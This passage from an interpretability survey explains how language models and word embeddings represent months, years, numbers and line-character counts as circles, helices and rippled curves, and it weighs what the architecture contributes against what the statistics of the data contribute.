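The placement of normalisation could also affect geometry. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained small models that normalise either before or after the attention and feed-forward parts. They then examined the output matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token and converts the final activation into next-token scores.

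Their measures included effective rank, which is high when a matrix uses many directions about equally, and the average cosine similarity between rows.

| Model | Placement | Loss | Effective rank, % of maximum | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million parameters | After | 6.59 | 49.7 | 0.91 |
| 4 million parameters | Before | 6.68 | 48.7 | 0.91 |
| 28 million parameters | After | 4.95 | 75.9 | 0.76 |
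| 28 million parameters | Before | 4.97 | 74.4 | 0.79 |

The placement of layer normalisation changed effective rank by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Using the same matrix for input and output tokens changed it by about 7 points, and training settings could change it by tens of points. Among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss of around 6.5, effective rank ranged from about 10% to 80%. Kulkarni and colleagues found that batch size and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had especially strong effects.

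We can infer little about circles or helices from the similarity between the two placements. Effective rank depends only on how strongly the matrix uses its different directions. Shuffling the rows for the twelve months would destroy their calendar order but leave the effective rank and the average similarity unchanged. Both designs also keep normalisation, so the comparison can't show what happens without it.

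## Months, years and numbers in models without these components

Older methods of turning words into vectors, such as word2vec, arrange the months in a circle and the years along a curve, even though they have no attention, position encoding or normalisation. The arrangement comes from how often these words appear near each other in text. The vectors for numbers show periodic patterns in every kind of network researchers have checked, and so does a plain count of how often each number occurs. However, the architecture affects whether a simple probe can read a number's last digit from its vector.

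### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles in language models through an automatic search. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2 small, three of the 1,000 groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order round a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles of days and months.

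GPT-2 has a position table and LayerNorm, while Mistral has RoPE and RMSNorm. The circles therefore don't depend on one particular kind of position encoding. But both models have some position encoding, some normalisation and a causal mask, so comparing them can't show whether the circles would form without any one of these components.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They asked 49 questions about days and 144 about months, such as what month comes four months after January. Llama 3 8B got 143 of the month questions right and Mistral got 125. GPT-2 has a circle of months but got only 10 right, slightly below chance. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation at the day or month token to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing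 the whole activation with one from another question.

This experiment shows that the model reads the starting month from the circle, but not that it finds the answer by moving round the circle. Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers, looked for a circle at the last token of the question, where the model produces its answer. The answer is available at that token from layer 18, but a circle appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the sum.

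### The months in a table of word counts

Karkada and colleagues obtained the same circle from word counts alone. They took the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, a text of 2.7 billion words after cleaning, and counted how often each pair occurred within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. From the counts they calculated

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

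where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of seeing words *i* and *j* together and $P_iP_j$ is what it would be if the words were unrelated. The value is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts, 1 for a pair that does so three times as often, and −2 for a pair that never does.

Word2vec learns vectors whose inner products approximate this table. Karkada and colleagues therefore skipped the training and took the table's leading eigenvectors, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues. This calculation uses no layers, so no transformer component can have shaped the resulting vectors.

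The theory assumes that the value for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. The diagonals of the table for the twelve months are then constant and wrap round at the ends, so its eigenvectors are cosines and sines. If *C*(*d*) is the value for months *d* apart, a wave that completes *k* turns per year has the eigenvalue

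$$\lambda_k=\sum_{d=0}^{11}C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}$$

with *d* = 11 counting as one month apart, *d* = 10 as two, and so on. For *k* from 1 to 5, month *m* has the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\lambda_k/6}\,\left(\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi km}{12}\right)$$

Suppose *C* is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation, down to 1/64 for months half a year apart. The three slowest waves are then:

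| Turns per year | Eigenvalue | Radius of the circle | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.58 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 13% |

PCA lists the slowest wave first, the one with one turn per year, so a two-dimensional plot shows the months in a circle. If January is at (0.58, 0), April is at (0, 0.58) and July is at (−0.58, 0). The wave with two turns per year gives January and July the same value, and April and October the opposite value. Plotting this second wave as height bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringle crisp. Karkada and colleagues found this saddle in real embeddings of the months.

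In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the calculation on a much smaller Wikipedia text of 17 million words. The interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence values, so the assumption holds well but not perfectly. On the circle with one turn per year, the median step between neighbouring months was 31 degrees, against an ideal of 30. The predicted and actual positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 over the first four components, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels. The shuffled score is above zero because they rotated the prediction to fit the data before comparing.

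In the word embeddings, the vector for "May" is out of place in the circle of months because "May" is also a common verb in the text. Karkada and colleagues therefore left it out when they calculated the principal components. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" on its own is out of place in every layer. When the prompt makes clear that the word is a month, the distortion fades through the layers, so the transformer can improve a circle that can form without it.

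### Removing the months from each other's company

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from months appearing near other months. Their abstract describes removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but they actually edited the table of counts, setting the value for every pair of months to what chance would give. They then calculated vectors with 1,000 dimensions from the edited table. The months, with "May" again left out, still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the original values that had been replaced.

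Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". December and January have similar relations to thousands of such words, so their vectors must be similar to reproduce the rest of the table. The deletion changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. Karkada and colleagues prove, in a simplified model where every word has a season, that changes to a fixed number of entries stop mattering as the number of seasonal words grows.

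With 1,000 dimensions, the vectors can reproduce only the strongest patterns in the table, and the seasons are one of these. If the vectors had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the table almost exactly, including the deleted entries, and the circle would disappear. In a smaller test, the twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help, because they have no season.

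Karkada and colleagues prove their results for word vectors and show that the shapes in Gemma match. A circle of months can therefore be explained without attention, position encoding or normalisation. Gemma's circle may still have a different cause, since a transformer learns from far more than pairs of words.

### Other shapes from other statistics

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that changing the statistics of the data changes the shape that networks learn, using artificial data whose correlations are known exactly. It generates each example by picking a random point on a circle and switching on "months" with a probability that depends on how close they are to that point. Autoencoders, which compress the data into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, learn patterns that match the correlations. Using points on a figure of eight or a sphere instead produces other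 patterns. With two or three hidden numbers, networks with and without a nonlinear step learn similar patterns. With more hidden numbers, the nonlinear networks begin to depart from the simple solution, so the correlations alone don't determine the geometry of every network.

Storan and colleagues applied the co-occurrence argument to music. They counted how often the 24 major and minor chords occur close together in 371 chorales by Bach. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, if the counts stay the same when the music moves to another key or when an inversion swaps major and minor. The counts nearly have this symmetry, and the prediction matched the chord vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. A transformer trained on chord sequences had the same structure, with a similarity of 0.91. In both comparisons, the researchers took the circles'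 sizes from the data they were predicting, so the result mainly confirms the symmetry.

The theory gives each word a place but doesn't require the points between words to represent anything. Gupta and colleagues' results on weekdays fit this. Engels and colleagues had found that the phrase "very early" on a day shifted the day's activation towards the previous day, and thought the ring might represent continuous time. Gupta and colleagues moved an activation up to halfway to the next day on the ring and asked the model what time a train would leave. The predicted time changed by about a minute, whereas an equally large shift outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that left the day uncertain ("usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday") moved the activation towards the centre of the ring rather than along the arc between the two days.

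Including more words fills in more of a circle in the word vectors. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the vectors for the 365 dates traced a closed curve, with the waves that the theory predicts.

### Years on an open curve

Years don't form a cycle as months do, so there is no reason for 1700 and 2020 to be close together. Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of two years falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. They prove that for a line with two ends, the components are still waves, but don't complete a whole number of cycles over the range. The first two components form an open loop. With a suitable rate of decay, the equations give the same horseshoe that Diaconis and colleagues derived for hypothetical legislators on a line.

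Engels and colleagues plotted the years of the twentieth century as a circle, but the shape may be such a horseshoe. A plot of two components isn't enough to distinguish them, because the ends of a horseshoe can come close together.

The word vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, except for kinks at the two world wars, which appear because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years. Gemma's curve is irregular because the model splits a year into its digits, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935, which share their last two digits, are unusually similar. Neither irregularity comes from the position encoding or the normalisation.

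The waves also explain why a linear probe can read off the year. Adding up enough waves of different frequencies can approximate a straight line, so a weighted sum of the components gives the date. Each faster wave makes the estimate more precise. Karkada and colleagues trained probes on 60 years between 1900 and 2020 and confirmed that the error on those years falls as the probe uses more components. A probe can therefore read a date from activations even if the model doesn't store it along a single direction.

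### The helix of numbers

Whole numbers also have no natural cycle, but the digits we write them with repeat. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) ran the numbers 0 to 360 through GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period, to the activations after the first layer and found strong peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers 0 to 99, the main component of the activations was also roughly a straight line.

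They fitted both patterns with the generalised helix, a straight line combined with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period of 2 puts even numbers at one point and odd numbers at another, rather than around a circle, because its sine coordinate is zero for every whole number.

The period of 100 is the least certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark included it partly because we count in tens. A wave with that period completes only one cycle from 0 to 99, and PCA finds a wave that slow in any smooth sequence. The waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 repeat too quickly to be explained this way.

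To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with an approximation to the right one. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the right answer:

| Replacement | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| The full activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Main components from PCA | 6.13 |
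| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix captures most of the information needed for addition, and nearly all of that information is in its circles. It is less complete for other tasks. It scored 5.16 on multiplying by 1.5, compared with 6.65 for the PCA components, and it also did worse than PCA on dividing by 5 with the remainder dropped and on solving *x* − *a* = 0. The activations must therefore contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

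Llama-3.1-8B uses the same periods for months. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the number waves on ordinary addition, then used them to change the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The model's answers shifted to match the new sum, but only when they made the waves ten times their normal size, which suggests that other parts of the activation also carry the sum.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every pair of models. But all eight are transformers, so we can't tell how much of this agreement comes from the data and how much from the architecture.

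### Why RoPE can't produce these periods directly

GPT-J and the other two models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied use RoPE, but its angles depend on a token's position, not the number the token stands for. RoPE also acts too late to create the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, which are already in the embedding table before any rotation. Its usual speeds don't fit either, since its fastest pair takes 6.3 tokens to complete a turn, longer than two of the three periods.

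RoPE could still have an indirect influence. Training adjusts the embedding table through layers that use RoPE, and in a numbered list the numbers and their positions increase together. GPT-2 doesn't use RoPE and its table has the same peaks, which makes this explanation unlikely. But GPT-2 has learned position embeddings, so a stronger test would require networks with no position encoding.

### The same peaks in every system

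Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Convergent Evolution* by measuring periods in the number embeddings of a wide range of trained systems. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. They also appeared in two modern recurrent networks, xLSTM and Mamba, the latter of which has no position encoding, and in word vectors made with two older methods, GloVe and FastText.

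Fu and colleagues also found the peaks without a model, by counting how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a collection of educational web pages and applying the same transform to the counts. The peaks probably appear because people write round numbers more often than neighbouring ones. If all multiples of ten were equally common and all other numbers equally rare, the counts would repeat every ten numbers. Their transform would have peaks at a period of 10 and at shorter periods, including 5 and 2.

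Fu and colleagues confirmed by experiment that the frequency of numbers is enough to produce the peaks in the embedding table. They trained a transformer with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of this text, but replaced every number with a random one drawn at the original frequencies, so "in 1945" might become "in 30". The model could then learn nothing about a number's meaning from its context, yet the peaks were almost the same as before.

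The peaks are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned arithmetic, and no evidence about its position encoding or normalisation.

### Why a peak doesn't separate the last digits

A more demanding test is whether a linear probe can read a number's last digit, which is its remainder after dividing by 10. Fu and colleagues score these probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. With ten equally common digits, a kappa of 85 means 86.5% of answers are correct.

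They prove that a linear probe needs a peak in order to work, but that even an arbitrarily large peak doesn't guarantee success. Their proof stores each number *n* as a single value:

$$e(n)=A\times(\text{last digit})+B\times(\text{number of complete tens})$$

Let *A* be 1 and consider the numbers 0 to 999. If *B* is 0.001, the number 347 has the value 7.034. All numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, well away from those ending in 6 or 8, so a probe can separate them perfectly from the rest.

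If *B* is 100, then 347 has the value 3,407. Its nearest neighbours are 346 and 348, and the next number ending in 7 is a hundred units away. A linear probe with ten answers can divide the line into at most ten stretches, and every long stretch contains all the final digits equally often, so the probe's accuracy is at most 10.9%, barely better than guessing.

The peak is exactly the same size in both cases because it measures how far apart the averages for the ten digits are, and *B* moves all ten averages by the same amount. The variance between the averages is 8.25 in both cases, but the variance within each digit is 0.0008 in the first and about 8.3 million in the second.

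Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a probe can look for a direction in which the digits differ and other variation is small. It fails if no such direction exists. This seems to have happened in an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, that Fu and colleagues trained on the same text as the transformer. The LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's, but its best ratio of variation between digits to variation within each digit was about a hundred times smaller, and its probes performed near chance.

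### What the text has to supply

To find out what makes the last digit readable, Fu and colleagues limited what a transformer could learn from the text. They gave some versions only short windows of text. In others, they restricted how many numbers could interact through attention, or replaced the numbers with sequences of numbers from other documents.

| Change in training | Kappa for the last digit |
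|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers interact | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers interact | 53.0 |
| Windows of eight tokens | 51.7 |
| Each number is isolated from the others | 45.0 |
| Windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers come from other documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers are random | About 0 |

All these versions had the peaks. How readable the digits were depended on the words around a number, on other numbers nearby and on having enough context to connect them. A model given only pairs of adjacent tokens still reached almost half the original kappa.

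Fu and colleagues trained the original model and the one with random numbers further on addition with six and nine digits, and the original learned much faster. But random numbers would harm a model's knowledge of numbers in many ways, so the readable digits may not be why the original learned faster.

### How the tokeniser creates a cycle

Experiments with transformers trained only on addition showed that the way a tokeniser splits numbers also matters. Llama 3's tokeniser breaks long numbers into groups of three digits. If the last groups of two numbers are 700 and 600, the model has to output 300 and carry 1 to the next group. Each output token is therefore the remainder of a sum after division by 1000, which also determines the remainders after division by 10, 5 and 2.

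With sums of numbers up to nine digits long, the models developed sharp peaks and nearly perfect kappas for 2, 5 and 10. With sums no larger than 999, every number fitted into one token and no sum wrapped round. The peaks varied from one training run to another, and the kappas stayed near chance. As a check, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit sums with two tokenisers. The usual pattern appeared with the tokeniser that split numbers into groups of three digits, but not with the one that kept most numbers whole.

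Changing the number base changed the periods. Models that added in base 15 had readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15, while those that added in base 16 had none. Fu and colleagues explain this by the factors of the base: addition splits into two smaller, independent problems in base 10 (2 × 5) and base 15 (3 × 5), but not in base 16. Three bases aren't many for testing this explanation, but the results are still hard to reconcile with a direct effect of RoPE, because its angles don't depend on the base used to write numbers.

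### Which parts of the architecture matter

Fu and colleagues also trained different architectures on the same web text. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent networks. PPMI is a table of word associations much like the one Karkada and colleagues used.

| System | Position encoding | Normalisation | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | RoPE | RMSNorm | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | None | RMSNorm | 78 |
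| Mamba-2 | None | RMSNorm | 77 |
| LSTM with residual connections | None | None | 39 |
| word2vec | None | None | 29 |
| PPMI | None | None | 27 |
| LSTM | None | None | Near 0 |

The optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, made a smaller difference. The first three rows show models trained with an optimiser called Muon. With the more common AdamW, the transformer's kappa fell to 72 and Gated DeltaNet's to 70, but Mamba-2's rose to 80.

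Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 show that readable digits don't require a position encoding. The same holds in larger published models, where the kappa for the last digit is 99.9 in both GPT-2, which has a position table, and Mamba-2.8B, which has no position encoding. Remainders after division by 7 are at chance level in most of the published models and reach a kappa of 84 only in DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest. Scale or newer training methods may therefore add structure that smaller models lack.

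Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, made the clearest difference. Adding them to the LSTM raised its kappa from near chance to 85 for odd and even numbers and to 39 for the last digit. Cutting the original LSTM from twelve layers to four had no effect. Fu and colleagues suspect that the plain LSTM's number vectors reflected little more than how common each number was. A likely reason is that, without residual connections, the signal from later layers reaches the embedding table only weakly during training, though they didn't test this. The probes read only the embedding table, so they would miss any digits an LSTM might compute in a later layer.

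The circle of months, the curve of years and the peaks in the number vectors all appear without normalisation, so none of these shapes needs LayerNorm or RMSNorm. The last digit is also partly readable without it in word2vec and the LSTM with residual connections. But the three systems with the highest kappas are the only ones that use RMSNorm, and they differ from the others in several other ways. Training the same transformer without RMSNorm, or adding RMSNorm to the LSTM with residual connections, would show whether normalisation helps to make the digits readable.

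## The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, is the best candidate for geometry that a model uses to compute something. The curve represents the number of characters since the last line break, and attention heads use it to detect when a line is nearly full. The circle of months and the peaks in number vectors tell us little about what a model computes, because word counts alone can explain both.

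### Breaking lines at a fixed width

Emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of limited width, so a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. The model receives only token IDs, so it can't see how much room is left on a line. It has to learn the length of each token, add up the lengths since the last newline, infer the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word will fit.

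Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, give an example of text wrapped at 50 characters. The last line is 42 characters long and ends "also called". If the next word is "tin", it fits, bringing the line to 46 characters. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a newline instead. The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku was predicting the breaks with high probability by the third line.

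### The shape of the count

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150, then ran PCA on the 150 averages. The first six components explained 95% of the variance. The averages formed a curve like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

These plots are weak evidence of rotation, because PCA finds waves in any smooth sequence. Six components would explain 91% of the variance even in a long random walk. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but as with the years, that doesn't mean the count lies on a straight line.

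The average vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for counts further apart have negative similarities, and those for counts further apart still have positive ones again. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing". A sequence that only drifts can't produce it, so Haiku's curve must double back on itself. In the staircase whose principal components are cosines, by contrast, the centred inner product between two positions keeps falling as they move apart and never becomes positive again.

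A learned dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, divides the curve into ten overlapping stretches. For example, one dictionary vector is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The stretches get wider at higher counts, so the model represents long lines less precisely.

### Removing and changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the curve's main components from one early layer. Prediction got much worse when the correct next token was a newline, and hardly changed otherwise. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

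They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for another count. They did this at the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers. Making the change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line.

Both experiments show that these six dimensions carry a count that the model uses. They provide less evidence about the shape, because the replacement vectors were Haiku's own averages. Any other arrangement of 150 distinct points might have worked equally well if the later layers had learned to use it.

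### Heads that rotate one curve onto another

The stronger evidence about shape comes from the attention heads that compare the count with the line width. Newline tokens encode this width, the number of characters between one newline and the next, and the encoding also lies on a curve. The two curves are only loosely aligned in the residual stream, where the probe vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25.

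Gurnee and colleagues found that in some heads, which they call boundary heads, the query and key matrices rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The highest similarity then rises to almost 1. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. This is the look-back mechanism proposed for GPT-2's helix, with characters in place of token positions. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such alignment, so particular heads have learned this rotation.

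The output of one boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters are left. For example, the first head's output is similar with 5 characters left and with 17 left. Other heads have different offsets, and their outputs change most over different ranges. Each head's outputs lie almost on a line, but the sum across heads forms a curve in two dimensions, with the numbers of remaining characters spaced evenly along it.

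Near the end of the network, the space left on the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a score based on this boundary ranked a token before a line break above a token elsewhere in 91% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

### How the heads build the curve

The count curve is a sum of outputs from several heads. In the first layer, the output of each important head lies close to a single line. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97.

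Each head roughly estimates the character count from the number of tokens in the line, at about four characters per token. One head attends to the last newline for roughly the first four tokens, and its output indicates a line of about 16 characters. After that, it spreads its attention over up to eight recent tokens. If none of its attention reaches the newline, the line must be at least about twelve tokens long, so the output indicates about 48 characters. The head also adjusts the estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

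Other heads make this switch at different distances from the newline. As the line gets longer, the sum moves first along one head's direction, then along another's. If those directions were all perpendicular, the path would be much like the staircase, and PCA would show waves in it. Part of the helix-like appearance may come from dividing the counting between heads. But perpendicular steps would not produce ringing, so the ringing must have another cause.

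### What position encoding can supply

A position encoding cannot provide the character count directly. It tracks the number of tokens from the start of the text, while the count returns to zero at each newline and depends on token length. The tenth token of a line might end at character 25 or character 60. The same token position in the text can also correspond to any count, depending on where the earlier lines ended.

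Position encoding could still help indirectly. A head that stops attending to the newline after four tokens needs some information about distance, which might come from a position encoding or from the causal mask. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's architecture, so outside researchers can't test which one provides it.

Because the counting starts at the newline, it is also easy to disrupt. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example, without changing the length of the line, drew some of the heads' attention away from the newline and made Haiku less likely to break the line. In files that record changes to code, "@@" marks a place where counting might reasonably restart. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols and delimiters.

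### Ringing from limited room

The architecture also contributes through the size of the residual stream, which has to hold all the model's information about a token. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use much of that space. Gurnee and colleagues show that fitting the counts into fewer dimensions is enough to produce ringing, in which the similarity between two counts alternately falls and rises as the gap between them grows.

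The paper's toy model places 150 points round a circle, so the sequence has no ends. Each point has a vector of length 1 that is similar to those of its near neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. These vectors need about as many dimensions as there are points. Similarity depends only on the distance round the circle, as it does for the months, so the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix are sines and cosines. The best five-dimensional approximation keeps the constant and the sine and cosine of each of the two slowest waves.

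If the original peak is very narrow, these waves have nearly equal strength. Two points separated by an angle θ then have a similarity of

$$\frac{1+2\cos\theta+2\cos2\theta}{5}$$

| Distance in counts | Angle | Similarity with full room | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 36° | 0 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 72° | 0 | 0.00 |
| 45 | 108° | 0 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 144° | 0 | 0.00 |
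| 75 | 180° | 0 | 0.20 |

The peak has become much wider, so nearby counts are harder to tell apart. Beyond it, the similarity goes negative and then positive again, as in Haiku. The fast waves that would have cancelled these swings are missing.

This calculation contains no attention, position encoding or layer normalisation, so ringing doesn't need any of them. But it assumes that a narrow peak is useful to the model and that the count gets only a few dimensions. The residual stream has far more than six dimensions, and training determines how many the count gets, so limited room favours the geometry but doesn't force it.

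The best approximation in the toy model is also linear, and nonlinear networks with more than a few dimensions can differ from it, as the autoencoders in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* did.

### The sphere in the physical model

Gurnee and colleagues also built a physical model of 100 points moving in six dimensions. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled curve that shows ringing, meaning that the similarity between two points rises and falls as they get further apart along the curve. In three dimensions, the curve resembles the seam of a baseball.

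The simulation rescales every point to length 1 after each step, which confines the points to a sphere. Otherwise they would probably keep spreading out, since each point attracts 12 others and repels 87. The rescaling also rules out a long straight line, which could easily keep neighbours close and everything else far away. So the physical model can't show that a shortage of dimensions would cause ringing if length were unlimited.

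The five-dimensional calculation is better evidence on this point. It starts with vectors of equal length and never rescales them. Their lengths stay equal because every point on the circle has the same relation to the others. Normalisation may discourage a straight line, but it isn't necessary for the ringing.

Gurnee and colleagues partly attribute the count's being a curve rather than a line to normalisation. Spacing the counts equally along a line would require long vectors, and after normalisation the line would cover at most half a circle. This pressure against a line may be weaker than the 150 counts suggest. Their probes had a typical error of 5 characters, so Haiku may distinguish only about 30 steps, and a centred line of 30 steps extends only 15 steps from the middle.

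The boundary heads also depend on a property that the physical model lacks. In Haiku, a single matrix can slide the whole curve along itself, moving every count to a slightly higher one. Most rippled curves on a sphere have no such matrix, but a curve made of sines and cosines does, because the matrix can rotate each sine-cosine pair by its own angle. Sines and cosines explain at most 10% less variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of PCA components, and the poorer precision at high counts accounts for some of that difference. The curve's shape may therefore come from the need to compare counts by rotation as well as from the limited number of dimensions.

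### Ripples without a transformer, and numbers without a curve

Similar ripples appear in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with no attention or position encoding. Some of its units respond to curved edges at particular angles, and their combined response traces a closed curve as the edge rotates. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found that the wave with one cycle per rotation held 58.9% of the variance in this curve, while those with two and three cycles held 18.3% and 12.0%. In artificial data containing only a plain circle and noise, the faster waves were hundreds of times weaker. Rippled curves therefore don't require components specific to transformers.

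Transformers also don't represent every ordered quantity as an ordered curve. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) finds that the representation of a number's size takes up four or five principal components and shows no clear order in the PCA plot, although a linear probe can read the size. In Gemma 2 models, by contrast, dictionary vectors divide up the depth of nested brackets much as they divide up Haiku's character count. If normalisation or limited room were enough to produce an ordered curve, number size should have one too.

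### The curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the curve in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline where one was due. They also found the layer where a linear probe predicted the character count best, and ran PCA on the average activations there.

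| Model | Newlines predicted | Best layer | R² of the probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (four sizes) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The count can be read from most of these models, but the best layer for reading it is later than in Haiku, and three components hold most of the variance instead of six. A readable count isn't sufficient for the task. The probe on the smaller of the two Pythia models does slightly better than the probe on the larger one, yet the smaller model predicts far fewer newlines.

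GPT-2 does worst, even though its position table gives it accurate token positions. GPT-2 XL predicts only 19.7% of the newlines, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicts 63.8%. Pythia uses RoPE, but it was also trained on different text from GPT-2. Sinii and Balagansky think the training data, and how much formatted text it contains, matter more than the position encoding.

The evidence for a helix is weaker in the open models than in Haiku. Sinii and Balagansky fitted a rotation to the first two principal components and found a period of about 155 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 177 in GPT-2. A period of 155 roughly matches the 150-character lines, so the curve makes about one turn over the range they plotted. PCA produces close to one turn from any drifting sequence. By a rough calculation, the same fit to a long staircase of 150 counts would give a period of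 about 180. The three stronger models turn a little further than the staircase would, and GPT-2 turns barely further.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, by Todd and colleagues, extended the range to 300 characters in Llama-3.1-8B. A helix with a period of 155 characters should have made nearly two turns, but the curve did not go round a second time in the three dimensions they used. An ideal helix captured 18% of the variance over this range, compared with 69% up to 150 characters.

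### Counting down in other tasks

A larger Llama model also compares two curves, in tasks that don't involve line width. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in layer 18 attended to the requested length, and their combined output grew as the end of the sentence approached.

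The same heads work when no length is given. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of 30 to 50 characters, followed by a third. They then replaced the activations at the end of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. In these heads, the keys for different lengths lie on one curve and the queries for different positions lie on another. In two of the three heads, the query for each position is most similar to the key for the matching length.

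Similarity falls away from the match and then rises slightly, which Dunefsky and colleagues identify as the ringing seen in Haiku. A slight rise is weaker evidence than a return to positive values, because it also occurs in a long centred staircase, where the first position has a cosine similarity of −0.61 with a position three-quarters of the way along and −0.50 with the last. The alignment of keys with queries is the more convincing parallel. It holds for the heads' handling of lengths in both words and characters, which token positions alone would not explain.

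### When the curve forms

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), Chaudhari trained a small transformer from scratch on synthetic text with a fixed line width. The count curve emerged in a fairly sudden transition, at the same time as the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

Early in training, deleting the directions that would later represent the count had no effect. As the curve formed, the same deletion did increasing damage. The architecture was the same throughout, so it can't have imposed the curve. Smaller starting weights delayed the transition. The timing is consistent with the curve forming because the task needs it, though some other change in the weights could have produced both the curve and the model's skill at the task.

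### Training the helix directly

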